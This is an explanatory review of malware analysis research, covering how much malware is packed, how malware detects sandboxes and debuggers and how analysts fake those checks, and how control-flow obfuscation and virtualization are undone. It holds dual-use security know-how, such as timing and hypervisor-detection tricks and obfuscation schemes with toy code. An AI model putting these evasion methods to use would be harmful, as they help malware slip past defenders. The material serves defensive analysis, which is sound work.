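The clearer gain was in recovering links to system functions. Some malware doesn't look up the functions it needs until its code is running. A copy made when the code first runs then contains calls to unknown addresses, from which an analyst can learn little. Minerva records where each call goes during the run, then writes a new program file with a working import table. It also separates the malware's calls from those of the program it runs inside. For one sample of Tinba, a malware family that injects itself into a Windows process, the older tool listed 1,666 calls to more than 350 functions as coming from the unpacked code. The correct count was 14 calls to ten functions.

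Korczynski then ran Minerva on 119 samples from 17 families. A third of the samples used more than one process, so the older tools' assumption of a single process would often have been wrong. Minerva is slow. Korczynski recorded only 25 seconds of each sample's activity and allowed up to two hours to analyse the recording. About 18% of the files Minerva rebuilt showed no system calls, partly because some contained only small fragments of code.

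### How much malware uses a packer

Published estimates of the share of malware that is packed run from about 1% to more than 95%. Roundy and Miller cite security companies' figures from 2007 and 2008, which put the share at 75% or more. The highest estimate comes from a thesis by Daniel Reynaud, who ran 100,000 samples in 2010 and found packing in more than 95% of them. *WaveAtlas* (2015) warns that 56% of the samples belonged to a single family because of how Reynaud had collected them. That can't explain the whole result, because even if every sample from that family was packed, at least 39,000 of the other 44,000 (89%) must have been packed too.

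Signature tools give much lower numbers. In the Anubis sandbox, a tool called Sigbuster recognised a known packer in at most 18% of samples in any year from 2007 to 2013, and in only 1.25% in 2013. Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues suggest that the tool's signatures had gone out of date, that malware authors had moved to packers of their own, or that some preferred simple packers that attract little suspicion. UPX's share of the recognised cases rose from 30% to 55%.

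Running a sample reveals any packer that restores code during the run, even a custom one, so this method gives higher counts. It can still miss packing if the sample stops early or waits. Korczynski cites an estimate that more than 80% of malware is packed, but in the 25 seconds he recorded, about half of his 119 samples ran no code that had been newly written to memory.

The platform also matters. In *MALET & Katalina* (2026), Attigah and Igbe examined 44,804 malicious macOS programs and found packing in 610 of them, or 1.36%, all with UPX. Two families, a password stealer and a piece of ransomware, supplied more than half of the collection, so their authors' choices strongly affect the result. Attigah and Igbe examined the files without running them, and acknowledge that their method may have missed some packers. The result therefore shows that known packers are rare in macOS malware, but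 custom packers could be more common than 1.36% suggests.

### Recognising the packer

Many tools that look for packing without running the file rely on entropy, a measure of how evenly a file uses the 256 possible byte values. Entropy ranges from 0 to 8 bits per byte. Encrypted or well-compressed data comes close to 8, and a typical tool flags a file as packed if its entropy is above 7.

Padding can defeat this test. Adding an equal number of zero bytes to an encrypted program lowers the file's entropy from 8 to about 5, although the program is as well hidden as before. The entropy drops below 7 once zeros make up a little more than a fifth of the file. Zhong, Qian and colleagues, in *Semantic Validation of Packer Identification Tools* (2026), found that files packed with MEW consisted on average of 28% zero bytes, and that most of their length was extra data after the end of the program.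 A test with a threshold of 7 caught 1.4% of them. Nearly all the files had at least one block of high entropy, but another tool, Bintropy, also required a high average and so did not identify them as packed.

Zhong and colleagues audited 17 packer identification tools on about 160,000 Windows files from 2017 to 2026. There were too many files to label by hand, so the researchers collected 81 unpackers and took a successful unpacking as proof of which packer had made the file. For one file packed with Themida, two tools reported UPX, another reported ASPack, two more reported tElock, and Bintropy reported that the file wasn't packed.

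On a test set of about 30,000 files, seven open-source tools identified the correct packer for 44.8% of packed files on average. A partly different group of seven detected packing in 63.6% of cases. Existing unpackers could open every file, so custom packers don't explain these misses. The tools' signatures were incomplete, and each tool covered different packers.

Combining the tools' signatures and adding checks from the unpackers' source code raised the rate of naming the packer correctly to 89.6%. Similar changes raised the detection of packing to at least 99%. These figures don't count false alarms, so a tool that called every file packed would score 100% on detection. One of the combined rules flags files with extra data after the end of the program, which many harmless installers also have.

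Identifying packers more accurately let Zhong and colleagues choose the right unpackers, which raised the precision of 14 programs that sort malware into families by an average of 13.6 percentage points. Without one program that had hardly worked before, the average gain was 7.4 points. For known packers, unpacking often failed because the wrong unpacker was used, or none, even though a working one existed. The audit can't show how well defenders handle new custom packers, because it counted only files that at least one of the 81 unpackers could open.

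## How does malware notice that it is being watched?

Unpacking a program by running it works only if the program behaves as it would on a victim's machine. Many malware authors therefore add checks for signs of an analyst or a sandbox, and a program that finds one may quit, wait, or do something harmless. By 2007, according to Securelist, some malware destroyed itself as soon as it started in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs on a real one.

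### What the checks look for, and how analysts fool them

Debuggers leave traces in the programs they control. Windows keeps a record for every running program, and one field in it shows whether a debugger is attached. Malware can read this field directly or by calling the Windows function `IsDebuggerPresent`. It can also look up which program started it. After a double click this is normally the Windows file manager, but during an analysis it may be the debugger. Analysts can defeat such checks by changing the results, for example by clearing the field before the malware reads it.

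Virtual machines differ from real ones too. A network card's address contains digits that identify its manufacturer, and virtual machine software often uses digits of its own. The `cpuid` instruction returns a description of the processor, and one bit in it can reveal a hypervisor, the software that manages virtual machines. *Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques* (Maffia, Nisi and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool called Pepper that fakes answers like these while a program runs. Each time the program executes `cpuid`, Pepper clears the hypervisor bit before the program can read it.

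A sandbox may also look like a machine that nobody uses. Operators run many sandboxes on one server, so each gets little memory and often a single processor core, which is rare in modern computers. The mouse pointer never moves. Pepper therefore reports four cores and a new pointer position at every request, and Maffia and colleagues put documents and spreadsheets on the disk. Some malware checks how long the machine has been running. McAfee's *Evolution of Malware Sandbox Evasion Tactics* offers a simple countermeasure, which is to start each analysis from a snapshot of a machine that has already been on for more than 20 minutes.

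Timing checks measure how much observation slows a program down. Suppose an instruction takes 100 ticks of the processor's counter on a real machine, but 2,000 on a virtual one because the hypervisor must step in. A program can detect the difference by reading the counter before and after the instruction. Pepper looks for two readings close together and shrinks the difference between them.

The ransomware Locky timed two Windows functions and checked whether one took at least ten times as long as the other. Shrinking every interval by the same factor would leave that ratio unchanged, so Pepper reports half of one interval and a twentieth of the next. If both functions take 400 ticks in the virtual machine, the program reads 200 and 20, a ratio of ten.

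Malware can also evade a sandbox by sleeping until the analysis ends. The sandbox can cut the sleep short, but then a program that checks the clock will detect that too little time has passed. Pepper keeps a virtual clock to prevent this. When a program tries to sleep for ten minutes, Pepper lets it continue almost at once and adds ten minutes to every later clock reading.

The malware Cutwail delayed itself by calling useless system functions in a loop instead of sleeping, so sandboxes had no sleep to skip. Some sandboxes also couldn't handle so many calls, although McAfee considered the pattern fairly easy for a better sandbox to detect.

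Malware also looks for the emulators that antivirus scanners use for generic decryption. These emulators imitate only part of Windows and return made-up answers for the rest. If an emulator gives every program the same computer name, for example, malware can recognize the emulator by that name. *A Large Language Model Approach to Generating Bypass Rules for Malware Evasion* (Sui, Noureddine and colleagues, 2026) shows the main routine of StealC, an information stealer that criminals rent out as a service. The routine checks for the emulator in Microsoft's Windows Defender, for a small memory, and for the system languages of countries its makers want to spare. Antivirus companies can vary the made-up answers and imitate more of Windows, but this slows scanning further.

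### Moving the observer out of reach

Analysts have become thorough at faking the results of the checks malware uses to detect a sandbox. When Sui and colleagues tried 228 publicly documented checks on four major sandboxes, only 17 still worked against at least one. But a malware author needs only one working check, and analysts can't fake the result of a check they don't know about.

Another approach is to leave nothing for the malware to find. Ether, a system from 2008, moved the monitoring into the hypervisor, underneath the operating system, so that no debugger or recording tool ran on the same machine as the malware. But the hypervisor has access only to memory and processor states, and the analyst has to work out which files and processes they belong to. The hypervisor also leaves traces of its own, so BareBox ran malware on real hardware without one.

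Analyzing malware on real hardware is expensive at scale because one server can no longer do the work of dozens of machines. Kaya, Chen and colleagues write in *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* that even these systems struggle to prevent evasion. Malware may still notice that nobody is using the computer.

Researchers can also detect evasion by running a sample in several environments, some of them virtual, and comparing the results, as BareCloud and similar systems do. A sample that is active on real hardware but idle in a virtual machine is probably hiding its behavior, and the analyst can learn this without knowing which check it used. The difference isn't proof, though, because malware also behaves quite differently from one ordinary victim's machine to the next, as Avllazagaj and colleagues found.

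### Why a perfect disguise is out of reach

In 2007 Garfinkel, Adams and colleagues argued in *Compatibility is Not Transparency* that nobody can build a virtual machine that a program written to detect it would miss. Adams worked for VMware, a maker of virtual machines. The makers want ordinary software to run correctly and fast, which doesn't require the virtual hardware to look real. VMware's product always imitated the same Intel chipset from the 1990s, so a program might find two AMD processors and 8 GB of memory on an old Intel motherboard. A maker could imitate more devices convincingly, but would have to keep doing so for every new device on the market.

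Even if someone did all this work, the virtual machine would still share the real processor with the hypervisor. Processors keep a small table of recently used memory addresses, and the hypervisor takes up some of its entries. Garfinkel and colleagues wrote a program that measures the size of this table twice, the second time while running instructions that cause the hypervisor to run. If the table seems smaller the second time, a hypervisor is present.

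Timing is the hardest thing to hide, because a program can measure it without reading a clock that could be faked. One processor core can run and count do-nothing instructions while another runs and counts `cpuid` instructions. The hypervisor has to handle each `cpuid` but not the do-nothing instructions, so the first count gets further ahead than it would on a real machine.

To remove every such difference, the virtual machine would have to simulate the timing of every component exactly. Simulators that did this ran about 25,000 times slower than real hardware, which stretches one second to almost seven hours. Malware could exit on a machine this slow. If the machine has a network connection, malware can use any message from outside as a clock. Keeping time consistent inside the machine only makes it fall further behind the outside world.

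This argument does not cover tools that disable particular checks, because an analyst has to know about a check before disabling it. Pepper's success against known checks therefore does not contradict the argument.

Garfinkel and colleagues didn't think virtual machine detection mattered much in practice. Companies were moving their servers onto virtual machines, so malware that avoided them would pass up more and more worthwhile victims. But Securelist predicted the same year that checks for debuggers, emulators and virtual machines would spread, because antivirus products had begun to classify programs by their behaviour.

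### How much malware makes these checks

Earlier estimates of how much malware is evasive varied widely, and each study counted something different, often in a small collection. Maffia and colleagues cite one study that found tricks aimed at the Anubis sandbox in 0.03% of 901,294 samples, and another that found checks for virtual machines in 81.4% of 883 samples.

They used Pepper to look for 53 publicly documented techniques in 183,340 Windows programs. The programs came from four collections:

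- 100,000 malware samples, 20,000 for each year from 2016 to 2020, with no family making up more than 5% of a year
- 69,700 samples from 697 families, 100 from each, which they ran as soon as the samples reached VirusTotal in December 2020 and January 2021
- 3,769 samples from targeted attacks, the work of groups that pick their victims
- 9,871 benign programs for comparison

Each program ran for five minutes, equivalent to a little over two minutes without Pepper's slowdown. To count the techniques a sample used, Pepper also had to defeat them, because a sample that quits after its first successful check never reaches the second. Pepper faked answers only for the 17 techniques that could otherwise have exposed it. It ignored requests from Windows' own libraries, which use `cpuid` and similar instructions for ordinary purposes. When malware tried to inject code into another process, Pepper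 redirected the code to a decoy process and kept watching.

Maffia and colleagues tested Pepper on four open-source programs written to demonstrate evasion and on 37 malware samples they had analyzed by hand. The tool found every technique they knew was there.

They then checked for the opposite error, calling innocent behaviour evasive. They took 10,000 samples that used one of the ten most common techniques and ran each twice. In one run, they gave the sample an answer suggesting that it wasn't being watched. In the other, they either left that answer out or gave a false one suggesting that it was being watched. If a sample did the same things both times, it probably hadn't been using the answer to hide.

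Four techniques failed this test: reading the time since the machine started, the hypervisor bit, the position of the mouse pointer, and the number of processor cores. They failed because about 92% of samples behaved the same either way. Each technique appeared in more than a fifth of samples, and the first two in more than half. Ordinary programs use the time to estimate how long a task will take, the pointer position to place a menu, and the number of cores to divide up work. Microsoft's C++ compiler puts a `cpuid` instruction into the start-up code of the programs it builds, whether or not the programmer intended it. By contrast, only 4% of samples ignored the answer to the common debugger checks.

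Maffia and colleagues excluded these four techniques from their results. Any sandbox that still reports them as signs of evasion will wrongly flag a lot of benign software.

| Collection | Programs that started | Share using an evasive technique | Average number of techniques in those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign programs | 4,905 | 8.4% | 1.3 |
| Malware, 2016 | 17,094 | 32.0% | 1.7 |
| Malware, 2017 | 18,367 | 32.0% | 1.9 |
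| Malware, 2018 | 18,852 | 29.8% | 1.9 |
| Malware, 2019 | 17,173 | 35.8% | 1.8 |
| Malware, 2020 | 18,306 | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Malware by family | 59,468 | 42.1% | 1.6 |
| Targeted attacks | 3,601 | 29.6% | 1.7 |

The rise from 32.0% to 40.4% is too large to be chance, given about 18,000 samples a year, but it may not reflect a general trend. With a limit of 5% per family, two large families that always used these techniques could account for all of it.

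Only 41% of evasive samples used more than one evasion technique, and 17% used more than two. Evasive samples wrapped in a known protector, such as Themida, used about four on average. Targeted malware was no more evasive than other malware.

Anti-debugging grew steadily over the five years, and about 80% of recent evasive samples used it, compared with 20% that checked for virtual machines. In 2016 and 2017, malware most often checked for the manufacturer's digits in VirtualBox's network address, but by 2020 this check had dropped out of the top 20. Maffia and colleagues suggest this happened because too many real victims now used virtual machines, as Garfinkel and colleagues had predicted. The data fit this explanation but can't confirm it. Securelist correctly predicted that checks would spread, but the growth came from checks for debuggers.

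Here, "evasive" malware includes programs that hinder analysis without checking for an observer. The most common technique, found in 8.9% of the malware from 2016 to 2020, was to erase the program's header from memory. This hinders analysts who copy the memory but does not detect them. Around 40% of evasive samples used techniques of this kind, so the share of malware that looked for an observer was smaller than the totals in the table.

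However, Pepper could recognise only techniques that someone had already published. About 12% of the malware never started, perhaps because of missing files or an unknown check. The collections also left out installers and programs for Microsoft's .NET platform, and everything ran on Windows 7. The figures only cover the years up to early 2021.

### How long a sandbox needs to watch

Malware should be able to outwait most sandboxes easily, because they stop early. For *Does Every Second Count?* (2021), Küchler, Mantovani and colleagues sent out a harmless program that reported back every ten seconds. Within a month, 32 sandboxes had run it, none for longer than about four minutes at a time, and only four had shortened its sleeps.

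To see what short runs miss, researchers ran about 86,000 fresh malware samples and 14,000 benign programs for up to 15 minutes each, between November 2019 and May 2020. They recorded each run in an emulator, then replayed it to log all the code the program had executed. Of all the distinct code that ran in those 15 minutes, 97% had run within the first minute and 99% within three. The programs kept making requests to the operating system at a steady rate, but the requests came from code that had already run, as when ransomware encrypts one file after another. More than half of the samples finished within a minute.

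Sleeping was a smaller problem than commonly believed. About 14% of the malicious samples called a sleep function, but only 3.1% slept for more than three minutes. A classifier trained to tell malware from harmless software did as well with the first two minutes of a run as with the first ten.

A run can level off before the sandbox has seen the whole program. A typical run executed only 10% to 40% of a sample's code. Malware that recognised the emulator and carried on harmlessly would level off too. Küchler and colleagues had also excluded about 10% of the samples for doing too little. Their emulator slowed programs down by a factor of 1.4 to 3.7, so the times would be shorter in a faster sandbox.

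How long a sample needs to run also depends on the analyst's purpose. Küchler and colleagues cite a 2011 study that ran samples for up to an hour and saw only 23.6% of the network addresses in the first five minutes. An analyst collecting addresses for a blocklist who stopped there would have missed most of them. Newer results are more favorable to short runs. In *The rhythm of execution*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability of learning anything further from a run at 9.2% after three minutes and 7.4% after five.

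Results from a sandbox may not carry over to real victims' machines, however long the sandbox runs. Kaya and colleagues tested detectors trained on sandbox recordings. When set to wrongly flag 1% of harmless programs, the detectors caught about 95% of malware in other sandbox recordings but only about 17% in recordings from users' machines. The drop was partly because the malware on users' machines had already got past other defences. Allowing for these harder samples lowered the 95% rate to about 60%, and much of the remaining gap came from differences in behaviour. Evasion added to the gap because malware that quits early leaves a very short recording. The detectors therefore learned to treat short recordings as suspicious, which didn't work on real machines.

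### Triggers and the paths not taken

Some malware stays inactive without checking for an observer, because it is waiting for a date, a command or a particular victim. Samples of Blackmoon, which attacks online banking, try to inject code into certain programs. None of those programs was running in Küchler and colleagues' sandbox, so the samples quit. StealC carries an expiry date for its criminal customer's licence. The copy that Sui and colleagues examined stopped working after 2 April 2023, so an analyst who ran it a day later would have seen it exit before it contacted its server.

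If the analyst knows about the date check, setting the sandbox's clock back gets past it. If not, a tool can explore several paths through the program. When the program reaches a decision that depends on outside information, such as the date, the tool saves a snapshot of the machine and follows one branch. Then it returns to the snapshot, changes the information and follows the other branch. With StealC, this would reveal both the branch where the program exits and the one where it steals data.

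Exploring many paths through a program is slow. A program with 20 independent yes-or-no decisions has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, paths, and running each one for two minutes would keep one sandbox busy for about four years. Tools can skip branches that seem unimportant, but Küchler and colleagues still judged the method too slow for services that analyse large numbers of samples. Forcing the program down a branch is faster, but the program may crash if it needs data that the skipped branch would have prepared. This approach also fails against environmental keying, where the missing data is the key that decrypts the code.

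In 2026, Sui and colleagues tried the more modest approach of finding the one decision that made a sample quit and skipping it. Their system, ABLE, gives a language model a record of the instructions leading up to the exit. The model writes a rule that identifies a few bytes of the check and has the sandbox's debugger jump over them. The sandbox then reruns the sample. If the rule fails or crashes the program, the model gets the debugger's log and up to two more attempts.

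The test used 334 samples from 2020 to 2024 that other tools had already marked as evasive, so the results don't show how common evasion is. The best pairing of one model with one prompt style got past the checks in 27.5% of samples. Four small models, each tried with four prompts, together got past the checks in 79%, because they tended to succeed on different samples.

The 79% figure is probably too high. ABLE counted a success when its rule matched and the sandbox reported at least one type of behaviour that was absent from an ordinary run. The most frequent new behaviour was a query about the keyboard layout, which is not in itself an attack. Each sample ran an average of about 41 times, and behaviour varies from run to run, so some of the new behaviour may have appeared by chance.

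In other cases the gain was clear. One sample of SystemBC showed no network activity until ABLE skipped the malware's check. The researchers could then extract its server's address. The whole experiment took about 765 hours on one machine, or roughly ten samples a day.

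## What does control-flow obfuscation do to a reader?

Even after an analyst has unpacked a program and got past its checks for observers, the code may be nearly unreadable because its author scrambled it before packing. Control-flow obfuscation rearranges the jumps and branches that determine the order in which instructions run, without changing the program's results. Authors often disguise the arithmetic as well.

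### One function in three disguises

Take an invented function that adds up the numbers from 1 to n:

```
unsigned total(unsigned n) {
    unsigned sum = 0, i = 1;
    while (i <= n) {
        sum = sum + i;
        i = i + 1;
    }
    return sum;
}
```

A programmer can read this in a few seconds. For n = 3 it returns 6.

Control-flow flattening cuts the function into blocks and puts them side by side in one endless loop. A variable records which block comes next, and a dispatcher (here the `switch`) jumps to it:

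```
unsigned total(unsigned n) {
    unsigned sum, i, state = 4;
    while (1) switch (state) {
        case 1: sum = sum + i; i = i + 1; state = 3; break;
        case 2: return sum;
        case 3: state = (i <= n) ? 1 : 2; break;
        case 4: sum = 0; i = 1; state = 3; break;
    }
}
```

For n = 3 the blocks run in the order 4, 3, 1, 3, 1, 3, 1, 3, 2. In a diagram of the code, every block leads back to the dispatcher, so the original loop is no longer visible. To find it, the analyst has to work out how each block sets `state`. This is easy with four blocks and plain numbers, but a real function may have hundreds of blocks and calculate which one runs next. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a related trick in a malicious loader. Ten jumps in its main function had no fixed destination, and nine instructions before each jump calculated where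 it would go. The analysts wrote a script to find them all.

An opaque predicate is a condition whose outcome the author knows in advance but an analysis tool has trouble determining. For example, n(n + 1) is always even, because one of two neighbouring whole numbers is even: 6 × 7 = 42 and 7 × 8 = 56. Block 1 can therefore become:

```
case 1:
    if (n * (n + 1) % 2 == 0) { sum = sum + i; i = i + 1; state = 3; }
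    else                      { sum = sum ^ n; i = i - 2; state = 4; }
    break;
```

The second branch never runs, but anyone who doesn't know this has to read it and make sense of it.

Roundy and Miller found no certain opaque predicate in the packers they examined, but the X-Tunnel malware, which attackers used against the US Democratic National Committee, was full of them. Bardin (2017) analysed two X-Tunnel samples with an automatic tool that worked backwards from each branch through a limited number of instructions and checked whether both outcomes were possible. In less than three hours, it identified half of the code as spurious. The malware used only two families of predicate, which made the job easier, but it mixed their calculations into the real code, and some depended on chains of up to 230 earlier steps. Longer chains could defeat a tool that looks back only a limited distance,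 although it doesn't always need the whole chain to reach an answer.

Mixed Boolean-arithmetic disguises a calculation by combining ordinary arithmetic with operations on individual bits. One identity replaces an addition:

x + y = (x XOR y) + 2 × (x AND y)

XOR adds each pair of bits without carrying. AND finds the positions where both bits are 1, which are the ones that produce a carry, and doubling moves each carry one place to the left. For 13 and 11:

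```
13            1101
11            1011
13 XOR 11     0110  =  6
13 AND 11     1001  =  9
6 + 2 × 9  =  24
```

The new expression still contains an addition, so a protector can apply the identity again:

```
((x ^ y) ^ (2 * (x & y))) + 2 * ((x ^ y) & (2 * (x & y)))
```

For 13 and 11 this gives 20 + 2 × 2, again 24. After a few more rounds, a single addition can fill a page. School algebra doesn't help much to shorten it, because rules such as factoring out a common term don't generally hold when the two kinds of operation are mixed.

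### A private instruction set

After all three changes, `total` still consists of ordinary processor instructions. Virtualization obfuscation replaces them with instructions for a processor that doesn't exist, and adds an interpreter that carries them out. Here is the original function in a made-up instruction set, with n in register 0, the sum in register 1 and i in register 2:

```
00   7C 01 00 00   put 0 in register 1
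04   7C 02 01 00   put 1 in register 2
08   19 02 00 18   if register 2 > register 0, go to 18
0C   E3 01 02 00   add register 2 to register 1
10   52 02 01 00   add the number 1 to register 2
14   A0 08 00 00   go to 08
18   3D 01 00 00   return register 1
```

Only the bytes in the middle column are in the binary, and they look like data. The interpreter reads the instruction at its current position, called the virtual program counter, and jumps to a handler, a short routine that carries out that kind of instruction. The interpreter then moves to the next instruction. A disassembler shows this loop and its six handlers, which would be the same for any other function translated into this instruction set. Another protected program may use different numbers, so that 7C means addition there.

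Copying the program from memory doesn't help, because the original instructions never reappear there. Rolles pointed out in *Unpacking Virtualization Obfuscators* that automatic unpacking assumes they will. Before reading the program, an analyst working by hand has to find the interpreter, work out what each handler does and where it gets its values, and write a disassembler for the new instruction set. If the next program has a different interpreter, the analyst has to repeat much of this work.

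Virtualization makes programs slower. *Symbolic deobfuscation*, by Salwan, Bardin and Potet, measured the slowdown for MD5, a common function for computing file fingerprints. MD5 ran 10 times slower under one interpreter, 100 times slower under two nested interpreters, and 6,800 times slower under three. This may explain why malware authors often virtualize only selected parts of a program.

### Recognising the interpreter

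The first automated tools looked for the typical parts of an interpreter, as a human analyst would. A system that Sharif and colleagues published in 2009 searched a recording of the malware running for memory accesses that looked like those of a virtual program counter. It then worked out the private instructions and used them to reconstruct the program.

This works as long as the interpreter has the expected design. *A Generic Approach to Automatic Deobfuscation of Executable Code*, by Yadegari, Johannesmeyer and colleagues, gives the example of the protector Themida, which also virtualizes its own unpacking routine. The 2009 system recovered only that routine, and an analyst had to do the rest by hand. Nested interpreters cause trouble too, because each has its own program counter. Whenever a protector's makers change the design, someone has to adapt the tool.

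### Keeping only what affects the result

The method that Yadegari and colleagues published in 2015 can be used without knowing how the interpreter works. Their tool records every instruction in a run, marks the values that come from the program's input and follows them forwards, and also traces backwards from the output. Instructions that play no part in turning input into output probably belong to the interpreter, so the tool removes them. It then simplifies the rest and draws a new control-flow graph, a diagram of blocks of code and the jumps between them.

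The marking has to be precise. Suppose a program calculates x XOR x, where x comes from the input. The result is always zero, but a simple tool would treat it as depending on the input and keep everything that uses it. Yadegari and colleagues therefore tracked individual bits and recorded which input each came from. On a search function protected with EXECryptor, tracking whole bytes left the control-flow graph almost as tangled as before, while tracking bits produced a graph close to the original.

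They tested the tool on 11 small programs, nine made from the source code of real malware and two of their own, which they protected with four commercial products. To score a result, they counted how many blocks and jumps they had to add or delete to turn one graph into the other, and divided by the combined size of both graphs. If two graphs have 100 blocks and jumps between them and differ by 15 such changes, they are 85% similar. The averages were:

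| Protector | Similarity to the original when protected | Similarity after deobfuscation |
|---|---|---|
| Code Virtualizer | 23.0% | 86.6% |
| EXECryptor | 8.7% | 86.4% |
| Themida | 7.6% | 85.1% |
| VMProtect | 16.9% | 81.2% |

The worst result was 46%, for a compression program under VMProtect. Two programs protected with Themida crashed the recording system and are missing from the averages. Of the three largest recordings, two took three to four minutes to simplify and the third took 79 minutes. Adding a second or third interpreter made little difference to the scores.

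Yadegari and colleagues also tried the tool on virtualized malware from the field, including samples of Kryptik and Vanbot. It removed the interpreters and the unpacking code in about ten minutes per sample. They gave no similarity scores for these samples, so the evidence is weaker than for the programs whose source code they had. In the Kryptik sample, the author had virtualized only the outermost unpacking routine. A tool that concentrates on the interpreter would have recovered that routine and missed the malware's own code.

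A similar graph doesn't guarantee the same behaviour, and a recording contains only the path that the program took. To find other paths, the tool had to work out which inputs would lead to them. This calculation often ran out of time or memory on the original recordings but succeeded on many of the simplified ones.

### Running a program on unknowns

Symbolic execution is the usual way to find such inputs. The tool runs `total` with n left unknown, instead of set to 3, and records how every other value depends on n. At each branch, it passes the condition to a constraint solver, a program that either finds an input satisfying the condition or shows that none exists. For the opaque predicate above, the solver would look for a number n that makes n(n + 1) odd. No such number exists, so the tool can delete the false branch.

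In 2018, Salwan and colleagues used this to turn virtualized code back into a working program. Their example function computes (1 + 2) × (x + (6 XOR 3)). Only x comes from the input, so the tool can calculate everything else and shorten the expression to 3 × (x + 5). Most of the interpreter's work disappears in the same way, because it doesn't depend on the input. The tool repeats this for each path it can reach, combines the paths, and passes the result to an ordinary compiler.

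The main test used 20 hash functions, which reduce an input to a short number. Salwan and colleagues protected each one with 46 settings of Tigress, an academic protector, giving 920 programs. The tool recovered all of them, and each recovered program gave the same results as the protected one on about 4,000 inputs. About 81% of the recoveries took less than five seconds on a laptop. The slowest, MD5 under two nested interpreters, took 70 minutes. The recovered programs were on average 29% shorter than the originals. Recovering programs under three nested interpreters needed more memory than the laptop had, so the researchers rented a server.

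They also attempted the Tigress Challenge, a public set of 35 protected functions. Before this, people had solved only the easiest group of five. The tool solved 25 functions, taking between 1.3 seconds and two hours 14 minutes for each. It couldn't handle the other ten, which generate machine code as they run. The challenge results are stronger evidence than those from the 920 programs, because the researchers didn't choose the combination of defences.

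All these functions suited the method, however. Each of the 20 in the main test had only one or two possible paths, and the method loses parts of a program that has too many. Even `total` has about four billion paths if n is a 32-bit number, because each value of n makes the loop run a different number of times. Malware that reads files, calls the operating system and waits for commands is harder still. The results show that virtualization alone is weak protection for a small self-contained calculation, such as a licence check, but they reveal little about how well it protects whole malware programs.

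### Learning from inputs and outputs

Symbolic execution can produce a correct formula that is still unreadable. A page of mixed Boolean-arithmetic may yield a formula that is also a page long. In that case it can help to ignore how the code is written. *Syntia* (Blazytko, Contag and colleagues, 2017) runs a piece of code on random inputs, records the outputs, and searches for a short expression that produces the same ones. This technique is called program synthesis.

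Suppose the disguised addition turns 13 and 11 into 24, 2 and 5 into 7, and 40 and 1 into 41. The expression x + y fits all three results, however long the disguised version is. The tool can't try every possible expression, so it uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method used in game-playing programs, to make more of its attempts with the kinds of expression that have come closest so far.

*Syntia* found the meaning of 489 out of 500 random expressions (97.8%) disguised with mixed Boolean-arithmetic, and of more than 94% of the arithmetic handlers in VMProtect and Themida. The handlers are the better test because they came from commercial products. Much of the work of learning a private instruction set is figuring out what each handler does, so a tool that labels the arithmetic ones saves the analyst a lot of time.

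An expression that fits the tests may still be wrong. If the code adds two numbers except when the first has one particular 32-bit value, a random test has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of revealing the exception. *AI-based Blackbox Code Deobfuscation* (2021) acknowledges that such methods are rarely sound or complete, though they often give good enough answers in reasonable time. They also work only on short pieces of code, so another tool has to divide the program first.

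### Defences aimed at the tools

One defence, the opaque constants that Moser, Kruegel and Kirda published in 2007, is older than most of these tools. It can hide a fixed value behind a logic problem called 3-SAT, a list of conditions like "A or B or not C" that must all be true at once. With three variables, there are eight conditions of this form, and each rules out one of the eight combinations of true and false. Together they rule out every combination, so a program can put random values into the variables and the answer will always be "false", or 0. Several such answers make up a number, such as the address of a jump.

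A static tool can confirm that number only by proving that no combination works. No known method does this quickly for every large problem, but running the program still reveals the number.

Against symbolic execution, an author can multiply the paths. *How to Kill Symbolic Deobfuscation for Free* (2019) starts with a toy program that checks an 11-character password. The symbolic execution tool KLEE found the password in 0.03 seconds. Virtualizing the program made it 40 times slower to run, and KLEE still found the password, although the extra code could stop it from exploring every path. The paper's own defences, called SPLIT and FOR, increase the number of paths exponentially. SPLIT adds branches that depend on the input, and FOR adds loops. A simple loop of this kind copies a character by counting up to it:

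```
for (k = 0; k < c; k++) copy = copy + 1;
```

The processor needs at most 255 rounds, which takes almost no time, but a symbolic tool faces 256 possible paths for each character and about 3 × 10²⁶ for all eleven. `total` causes the same difficulty by accident. An optimising compiler can replace loops this simple with a plain copy, a weakness of the illustrations that is noted in the paper. The researchers wrote the password program themselves, so it shows how the defence works but not how well it would protect real malware.

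All four people who built Syntia later helped create Loki, a protector meant to resist taint analysis, symbolic execution and program synthesis together (Schloegel, Blazytko and colleagues, 2022). Program synthesis has trouble only when the code does something complicated, however it is written. Loki therefore makes each handler do something more complicated than a single addition or comparison, which cut the success rate of synthesis to 19%. The researchers tested their own protector against existing tools, so the results don't show how long it would hold up once an analyst had a reason to write a tool specifically for Loki.

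Obfuscation may not need to hold up for long. *Breaking State-of-the-Art Binary Code Obfuscation*, a 2018 talk by Blazytko and Contag, gives its purpose as complicating reverse engineering, with the word "prevent" crossed out. The talk also quotes a developer of the 2007 game BioShock, who considered its copy protection a success: "We were uncracked for 13 whole days."

### FinFisher

FinFisher, also known as FinSpy, is commercial spyware that repressive governments have used against political opponents. According to ESET (2018), a Slovak antivirus company, the last thorough public analyses covered samples from 2010. The developers then added much stronger protection, and one security company admitted it could not extract the spyware's server addresses.

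ESET found new FinFisher campaigns in mid-2017 and published a guide to removing the malware's protection in January 2018. The same month, Rolles explained the whole process step by step in *A Walk-Through Tutorial, with Code, on Statically Unpacking the FinSpy VM* (2018), and remarked that it involved no particularly new techniques. Analysts already knew how to get past the interpreter, but it had kept most people from reading the code because the work took so long.

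Microsoft also analysed FinFisher, and its account shows where the time went. The code was full of useless instructions and constant jumps. No existing plug-in for the disassembler IDA could undo this, so the analysts wrote one. Underneath they found an interpreter with 32 handlers, which were also obfuscated. They worked out the handlers one at a time, then spent "many hours" writing a program to rebuild the real code. This led to a second interpreter, for 64-bit machines, with slightly different instructions. One was a conditional jump that the program either always took or always ignored, which made it an opaque predicate in the interpreter's own instruction set. For the second interpreter, the analysts only had to update their existing script.

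FinFisher's authors used the interpreter to protect checks for sandboxes, virtual machines and debuggers, which made both static and dynamic analysis harder. An analyst who ran the spyware in a sandbox would set off the checks, and one who read the code to identify them would first have to understand the interpreter.

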